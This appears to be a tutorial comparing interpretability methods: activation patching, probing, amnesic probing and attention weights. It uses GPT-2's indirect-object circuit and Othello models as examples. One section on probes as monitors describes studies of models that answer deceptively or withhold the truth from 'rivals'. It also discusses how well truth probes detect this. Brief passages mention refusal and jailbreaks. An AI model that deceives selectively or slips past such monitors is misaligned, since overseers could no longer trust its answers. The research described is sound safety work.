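# Comparing causal intervention methods for interpreting neural networks: what each assumes and when to use it

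## Background: activations, interventions and a running example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network turn an input into an output. The vectors of numbers that these parts compute on a given input are called activations. Researchers can read an activation, for instance by training a small classifier (a probe) on it. They can also overwrite it while the network runs, which is called an intervention, then let everything after it recompute and observe how the output changes. Interventions differ mainly in what the researcher writes in, which can be zeros, an average, or an activation from another input.

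Two careful researchers can apply these methods to the same component and reach different conclusions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, lists some choices that affect an intervention's result but that authors often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric, and the reference distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that supplies the replacement.

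### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. Each token position has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts as this vector and that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer contains two kinds of component, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in these terms. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from their streams, and adds the result to the current stream. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time: it reads the stream there, passes it through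 a nonlinear function, and adds the result back. If x is the stream entering a layer, then

x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since components only add to the stream, the logits split into a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Models also rescale the stream just before the final step, so the split is exact only if that scale is held fixed. Components still depend on each other, because each one's input includes the outputs of earlier ones. If a researcher overwrites the output of a head in layer 3, every later layer receives a different input.

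All of these vectors are in the computer's memory during a run, so a few lines of code can save one or replace it, and the rest of the network then computes from the new value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and manipulate every variable of a network with perfect precision. The same prompt and the same overwrite give the same logits each time. Researchers can therefore replay the same moment thousands of times, which a neuroscientist who damages a brain region cannot do. This control doesn't settle what a change in the output means, and most of the arguments about these methods start with that question.

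### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

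GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads, which is very small by 2026 standards. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, in both name orders, using 100 single-token English first names, so words line up by position across prompts from the same template. Across 100,000 prompts, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. They attributed the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components said to carry it out. The circuit contains 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the full model's score.

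Many interventions need activations from a second prompt. The prompt under study is the clean input. The second prompt, which differs from it in the feature of interest, is the counterfactual input (many papers use the term "corrupted").

| | Prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Counterfactual, three different names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | none |
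| Counterfactual, other giver | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |

When the sentence uses three different names, its grammar stays the same but no name repeats, so nothing indicates who the recipient is. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from prompts of this kind.

The second prompt determines which components an experiment can find. If a head signals only that some name should come next, its output is much the same on all three prompts, and copying it from one run to another changes little. The experiment detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare several variants of the IOI sentence by what each can reveal. Changing the giver traces the value and position of the indirect object. Changing every name reveals the widest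 range of components, which suits a search for all the relevant ones.

### Measuring an effect

Activation patching means replacing an activation with one recorded on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first run uses the clean prompt and saves the activations. The second uses the counterfactual prompt and records the output. The third repeats the second, but replaces one component's activation with its saved clean value. If this moves the output towards that of the clean run, the component carries something relevant to the answer.

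The researcher then needs a number for "moves towards". The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). On the IOI prompts of Wang and colleagues it averages 3.56 for the unmodified model. To compare effects across prompts, Zhang and Nanda rescale it:

normalised effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

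Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the prompt with three different names, and patching in one head's clean output raises it to 0.95. The normalised effect is (0.95 − 0.1) / (3.5 − 0.1) = 0.85 / 3.4 = 0.25, so patching this head restores a quarter of the gap. This doesn't mean the head accounts for a quarter of the behaviour, because effects need not add up. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers of a larger GPT-2 model together, on a different task, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that a patch can overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model the other way.

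The choice of metric affects whether we can detect heads that push the model away from the right answer. Suppose patching a second head lowers the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.58. Its normalised effect is −0.68 / 3.4 = −0.2, a clear sign that the head works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small and named them Negative Name Mover Heads. They can go undetected if the metric is the probability of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda measured that probability at about 0.0005 when the prompt contained three different names, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.0005, which is too small to see on a plot.

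Probability can also miss negative heads when the change to the prompt is milder. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the giver, the probability of the original answer averaged 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which put the negative threshold at −0.027. One of the two negative heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. They detected both with logit difference. The problem arises because the probability starts near zero. If the researcher instead patches counterfactual activations into the clean run, "Mary" starts near 49%, and its probability has room to rise or fall.

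Probability also distorts the size of a component's effect, because the same change in a logit can change the probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. If a component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of "Mary" increase by a factor of about 7.4. That raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 0.2% only to about 1.5%.

Logit difference ignores any component that raises the logits of both names equally, which is usually what one wants. But it can also rise because the "John" logit fell while the "Mary" logit stayed the same. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can therefore look helpful, since the counterfactual run may start out strongly favouring the wrong answer. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

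A third metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole output distributions. For the clean distribution P and another distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), which is zero when the two match. The patching effect is the counterfactual run's divergence from the clean run minus that of the patched run. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it penalises deviations in either direction. However, it also includes changes unrelated to John or Mary.

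### Three kinds of question

A method's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to measure. For the first patch above, the estimand is the average change in logit difference, over a stated set of prompt pairs, when we give one head its clean output in the counterfactual run. Changing the set of prompts, the replacement or the metric changes the estimand, even if the code hardly changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly treats the sampling of components as part of what defines the population of tests that a reported average describes.

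Estimands also differ in kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability questions using Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

Suppose researchers label a set of prompts by whether the model refused, and find that the activations at some layer predict the label. This association shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, meaning that an outside classifier can extract it. But something in an earlier layer may be causing both the activations and the refusal, so the researchers cannot conclude that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

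Next they overwrite the activation and find that the model refuses more often. This shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't conclude that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since another pathway might have the same effect, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is fair only for the effect of a particular overwrite on the prompts tested.

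A counterfactual question is about a single run that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak worked on one prompt, researchers might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. They can't generalize even a sound answer to other inputs unless they also have a structural model, an account of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone does not answer counterfactual questions, because it supplies only the second of three steps in Pearl's scheme: infer the unobserved factors behind the actual run, change the variable, and work out the consequences with those factors held fixed. This could be answered by noting that a network with fixed weights and a fixed prompt has no unobserved factors to infer, so the patched run is what would have happened. Geiger and colleagues do model networks as deterministic and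 describe their behaviour as counterfactual. The reply seems right for claims about activations. It is much weaker for claims about refusal or honesty, because the doubtful step there is the link between the concept and the vector, which rerunning the network does not establish. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as open.

Published claims are often worded in a way that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found this in 53.5% of the claims they could score. In a typical case, a paper presents a probing result as a statement about what the model "encodes". Language models annotated the claims with partial human checks, and the figure falls to 47.0% under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The study measured only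 wording, and Joshi and colleagues caution against taking it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

### One operation, several names

The names of the interventions aren't settled either. Activation patching, resampling ablation, causal tracing and interchange intervention can all mean saving an activation from a run on one input and writing it into a run on another. Zhang and Nanda treat all of these except resampling ablation as synonyms, and Heimersheim and Nanda include that too. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend avoiding "causal tracing", because the term first referred to a specific procedure that adds random noise to the token vectors instead of using a second prompt.

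Recent papers use the terms for these interventions inconsistently. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines activation patching as copying clean activations into the corrupted run, whereas *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines it as copying corrupted activations into the clean run. The two directions can identify different components, so a reader who assumes the wrong one may misread the result. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies "resample ablation" also to zeroed activations, which do not come from a sample, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "interchange ablation". Authors who distinguish the terms usually do so according to the question they are asking.

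| Name | What the researcher does | Question | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one input's run into another's, in either direction | Does this activation make a difference to the output? | One direction only, as in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* |
| Resampling ablation | Copies an activation from another input into the clean run | What breaks when the component no longer carries information about this input? | Includes zeros in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* |
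| Causal tracing | Copies clean activations into a run with noise on the token vectors | Which activations restore the answer? | Any activation patching, for Zhang and Nanda |
| Interchange intervention | Copies an activation between runs and compares the output with an algorithm's prediction | Does the activation play the role of a named variable in that algorithm? | A synonym of activation patching, for Geiger and colleagues |

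## Decodability: what a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, keeping the model's weights frozen. In the running example, one could save the residual stream at the final position on thousands of IOI prompts, label each prompt by whether the recipient's name came first or second, and train a probe to predict that label.

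The simplest choice is a linear probe. For an activation h and K possible labels, it computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where the matrix W has one row of weights per label and b holds one offset per label. Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy over n labelled examples:

L(W, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The training loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the right labels. The researcher then reports the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. Some researchers replace the linear probe with a small MLP, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns.

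Probing estimates how well a classifier of the chosen kind can predict a property from an activation, on a stated distribution of inputs. This quantity is defined without reference to the model's output, and Joshi and colleagues class it as an association.

### From "decodable" to "used"

It is tempting to go from an accurate probe to the conclusion that the model uses the property. That argument needs four premises:

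1. The probe predicts the property from the activation on new inputs.
2. It succeeds because the activation carries the property, and not because the probe memorised the labels or found something that merely accompanies the property.
3. Later components read the part of the activation that the probe relies on.
4. What they read changes the behaviour in question.

Held-out accuracy supports only the first premise. The second premise fails if, for example, the recipient comes first in every prompt about a store and second in every prompt about a school, because the probe can then score perfectly by detecting the place. The fourth fails if later components read the property for another purpose, or if their effects on the output cancel.

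An example shows how the third can fail. Let z = +1 if the recipient's name came first and −1 if it came second, and suppose the activation has two coordinates, h = (z, 3z). Either coordinate alone determines z. But the next layer computes 2h₁ + 0h₂, so the second coordinate has no effect on its output.

Now train a linear probe by gradient descent from zero weights. Every example pushes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so the probe's score becomes c(h₁ + 3h₂) for some positive c, and its sign gives the prediction. Accuracy is 100%, but nine tenths of the score comes from the coordinate that the next layer ignores. For a prompt with z = +1, overwriting one coordinate at a time gives:

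| Activation | Probe's score | Next layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), unmodified | 10c | 2 |
| (1, −3), second coordinate flipped | −8c | 2 |
| (−1, 3), first coordinate flipped | 8c | −2 |

One edit reverses the probe's prediction without changing the network's output, and the other reverses the network's output without changing the probe's prediction. More test data would not have revealed this, because the two coordinates always agree on ordinary inputs.

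Transformers contain unread information of this kind by design. The model predicts the next token from the final position's stream alone, so information in the stream at "Mary" after the last layer cannot affect that prediction, because no later layer can move it to the final position. A probe may still easily decode the name from the stream at "Mary".

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects and found that what a probe could decode did not always match what affected the model's answer. In the final layers, a linear probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from image patches containing an object, but patching those activations between images no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same image patches, yet patching their activations could change the answer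 from 1 to 2. The patched model did not always reach the right total, and in one test with three objects it never got past 2. The middle-layer activations therefore probably carry something that contributes to the count, rather than the count itself, and a probe for the exact count would miss it.

### Controls on the probe

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on the language model ELMo. The real task was labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context. A probe can solve this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

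| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and far more on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

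However, random tags are an odd baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which is not enough for real English, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

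A probe can also have high selectivity when it detects only a correlate of the target property, because it will still beat random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Researchers need a control that targets the confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen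 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, change the measure instead of adding a second task. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the labels cost −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits, which is the training loss again, summed and in different units. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so its cost must count too. In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train a probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next:

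total length = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ pₛ(labels in block s + 1 | their activations)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, which Alice sends without any probe, and pₛ is the probe trained on the first s blocks. If the pattern is simple, the probe learns it from few examples, so the later blocks take few bits to send.

On ELMo's first layer, a two-hidden-layer MLP scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths differed far more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, 173 kilobits against 302. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, so the researcher doesn't need to search for a probe of the right size. It still measures how easily a probe can extract a property, so the ignored coordinate in the two-coordinate example would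 have a very short code.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether models encode properties that their task doesn't require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense on sentences whose tense varied. For one recurrent encoder, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after training on an ordinary sample of the same size, compared with 50% for chance. Much of this accuracy came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialised word vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

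They also built an artificial task in which a model judged whether two strings began with the same letter. When they inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, a probe could detect it well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. These experiments contradict the rule of thumb that a network keeps only the information it needs. The method is hard to apply to a large language model because it requires retraining the model and because almost any property of text helps predict some next token.

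### Removing a property or editing it

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete the property and check whether the model gets worse. For a single direction w, the deletion is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

After this deletion, a probe with weights w gives every input the same score. A new linear probe may still decode the property from another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains one, deletes its directions as well, and repeats until the latest probe does hardly better than always predicting the most common label. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can decode.

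They applied it to BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that fills in missing words. They removed the directions just before the step that predicts the word, and as a control they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal, % | After random removal, % |
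|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Part of speech is the clearest positive result, because removing it lowers accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy further, but this is weaker evidence, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random does nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the true labels again after the deletion and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered for the other properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had destroyed other information too.

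The probe found phrase starts easily, but BERT predicted words just as well without them, so a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the input. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal hurt prediction, though six properties are far too few to settle the general relationship.

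Researchers can also edit a property to a new value and check whether the output changes to match. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without receiving a picture of the board. They probed its activations for whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of tiles wrong, while a small MLP got as few as 1.7% wrong. They then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP's output matched a board with one tile changed, and the model's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board.

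Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. If m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a tile is black when m · t = +1. No linear function of m and t computes this product, which explains the gap. The earlier linear probes failed because of their labels, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

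The linear probe also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Without an edit, the model's predictions disagreed with the legal moves on the target board in 2.72 places on average. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, and the gradient method reduced it to 0.12. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state, because simply damaging the model would not produce the specific new moves that the edit does. It does not rule out that the model also finds legal moves in other ways. Late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it did the full board, which suggests that a simpler computation handles some of those positions.

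### Completeness against selectivity

An edit can leave traces of the old value or disturb properties that the researcher meant to leave alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both faults. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target property. Selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define differently, is how little the edit changes other properties. The researchers measure both with "validation probes", which are trained on separate data and not used to make the edit.

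Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve is the number of "keys". For an edit from singular to plural,

completeness = 1 − ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − P*(v)|

where P is the validation probe's distribution over the values v after the edit, and P* puts all its probability on "plural". For a removal, P* is uniform, and they rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity applies a similar formula to the other property before and after the edit. The harmonic mean of the two scores, called reliability, is low if either score is low.

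| Method, in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: pushes the activation across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: takes a gradient step against an MLP probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: removes linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Each method's strength is adjustable, and beyond some point a stronger edit becomes less selective without becoming more reliable. No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that the trade-off matters because, when a powerful edit also disrupts much else in the model, a change in behaviour may have nothing to do with the target property.

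INLP's low completeness may partly be an artefact of the measurement. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes learned from only those two cases, and their output on an activation stripped of number is hard to interpret. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility and regard it as a problem with the idea of removal rather than with INLP in particular. The problem also exposes a circularity, because the evidence that an edit worked comes from another probe.

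Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary may not match the distinction the model uses. Their method edits the activation without a probe, moving it along the gradient of a logit difference, for example to raise the logit of "are" and lower that of "is". On natural agreement sentences in Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.87 for reliability, against 0.77 for AlterRep. This makes it a good way to control the output. It is weaker as a test of whether the model uses grammatical number, because the edit targets the verb directly and would change it whether or not the model normally uses number to choose the verb.

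Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, write that researchers who use probing with ablation assume that the property sits in the part they remove, that the removal is complete, and that the change in behaviour reflects the property. They found that papers seldom state these assumptions.

### Probe accuracy and causal effect in recent models

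Recent studies repeat the comparison on open-weight language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. The most detailed, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), examines a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It breaks the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. It then ranks the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appear in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

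They then ablated sets of 16 features while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. Ablating features on both lists changed 13% of the answers, ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the output. The result for the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them affected the model's answers only slightly, even though it shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did. On held-out data the difference was smaller, with the shared features changing 12% of the answers and the probe-only features changing 8.5%.

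*Decodability is Not Causality* concerns one probe in one model, and the relationship between decodability and causal effect varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extracts directions for relations between a concept and its parent category, then tests how well they recover the parent and how well they control the model's word predictions. Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly high on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but low causal scores.

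Probe accuracy may not identify a single direction to test. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes for three kinds of failure on medical questions were 51.2% accurate. Directions computed from contrasts between groups of activations were 51.5% accurate, compared with about 35% for a random control. The two sets of directions differed markedly, so finding no effect from steering along one set does not rule out an effect from the other.

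### Probes as monitors

A probe that flags deceptive answers for human review can be useful even if the model never uses the direction the probe relies on, because the task requires only prediction. The ablation results of Tiwari and colleagues are therefore no objection to such a monitor. Its usefulness depends on whether it still predicts well on the inputs it receives once deployed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer truthfully or not depending on whether the context presents an ally or a rival. A truth probe fitted only on ally contexts failed completely at a layer where a probe fitted on both kinds of context recovered the truth perfectly. When a model is always truthful in the training contexts, "this is true" and "this is what the model will answer" have identical labels, so the probe can learn to predict the answer instead of the truth, and then fail when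 the model lies.

The probe fitted on both contexts would make the better monitor, but its perfect accuracy did not mean that pushing along its direction would easily change a model's answers. In one model, which never told rivals the truth, small pushes produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. Larger pushes could still have an effect.

### When to use a probe

A probe is suited to testing whether a layer carries a property in a form that a simple classifier can extract, at which depth the property becomes extractable, or whether a monitor could detect it. A probe also takes little compute, which makes it useful for choosing candidates for an intervention. It is the wrong tool for showing that a component contributes to a behaviour, and a low score is weak evidence that the component does not.

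Probing assumes that the researcher can name the property in advance and label it correctly, which the Othello work shows can be difficult. The researcher must also choose a class of classifiers, and a negative result holds only for that class. Probing also needs a held-out set in which likely confounds are uncorrelated with the property. For the IOI probe, that means new templates and new names, with the order of the names balanced within each. A random split of the original prompts would preserve every confound.

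Probing rarely requires much computation. The model runs once on each input, and the saved activations can be used to train many probes. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for all 64 Othello tiles has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights per layer, and it converged after about 100,000 training samples. Control tasks roughly double the training, and measuring online description length requires training a series of probes on growing subsets of the data. Labeling usually takes more work, because every new property needs its own labels. A short program can label Othello boards without error, but for a property such as deception, people must first decide what counts as an instance.

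## Attention weights as evidence

Unlike a probe, an attention map needs no labels or training, because the model computes its attention weights on every run and a researcher only has to plot them. But the map alone is not enough to establish that a head caused the model's answer, even if the head in the running example puts most of its weight on "Mary" just before the model answers "Mary".

### What a weight is

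At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight from position i to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over position i and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(xⱼ) = vⱼ W

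The matrix W projects a value vector to the dimension of the residual stream. The weight αᵢⱼ is the share of position j's value vector that the head copies to position i. It is not position j's share of the head's output, because the vectors f(xⱼ) differ in length and direction. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, even when its weight is large.

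Suppose a head at the final position of an IOI prompt attends to three earlier tokens, and f(x) has only two coordinates:

| Token | Weight | f(x) | Weight × f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| Mary | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| John | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |

On an attention map, "When" dominates. But "Mary" contributes 7.5 times as much to the output.

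### Where a head reads, what it moves and whether it matters

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from. They don't show what information the head moves or whether the model's output depends on that head, though people also use attention maps to support claims about both.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, an attention map would not distinguish the heads that promote the right answer from the heads that suppress it. The Name Mover Heads attend to the recipient's name with an average weight of 0.59, so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy names. They tested this by taking the residual stream at each name, computing what a head would write if it attended only to that position, and converting the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Mover Heads attend to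 names in the same way but write the opposite. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time.

Even if a head copies the right name, we need an intervention to show that the output depends on that head, because another head may supply the same name.

### The "attention is not explanation" dispute

Researchers first argued about this with much simpler models. Many text classifiers of the late 2010s used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the classifier based its decision on that average. Papers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a decision.

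If the words with the highest attention weights are the reasons for a model's prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both conditions in *Attention is not Explanation*. For the first, they compared the ranking of words by weight with the ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

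For the second test, they held the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. They found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the label and changing the weights changed the prediction.

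Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead set a weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, so that the weighted average would not shrink in a way that never occurred in training. In their hierarchical recurrent models, which attend first to words and then to sentences, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision for 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. The weights therefore carry some information about importance, but the decision usually stays the same even without the most-attended item.

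They then removed items in order until the decision changed. In 10 of 16 models, ordering by gradients alone required fewer removals than ordering by attention weights for over half of the documents. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

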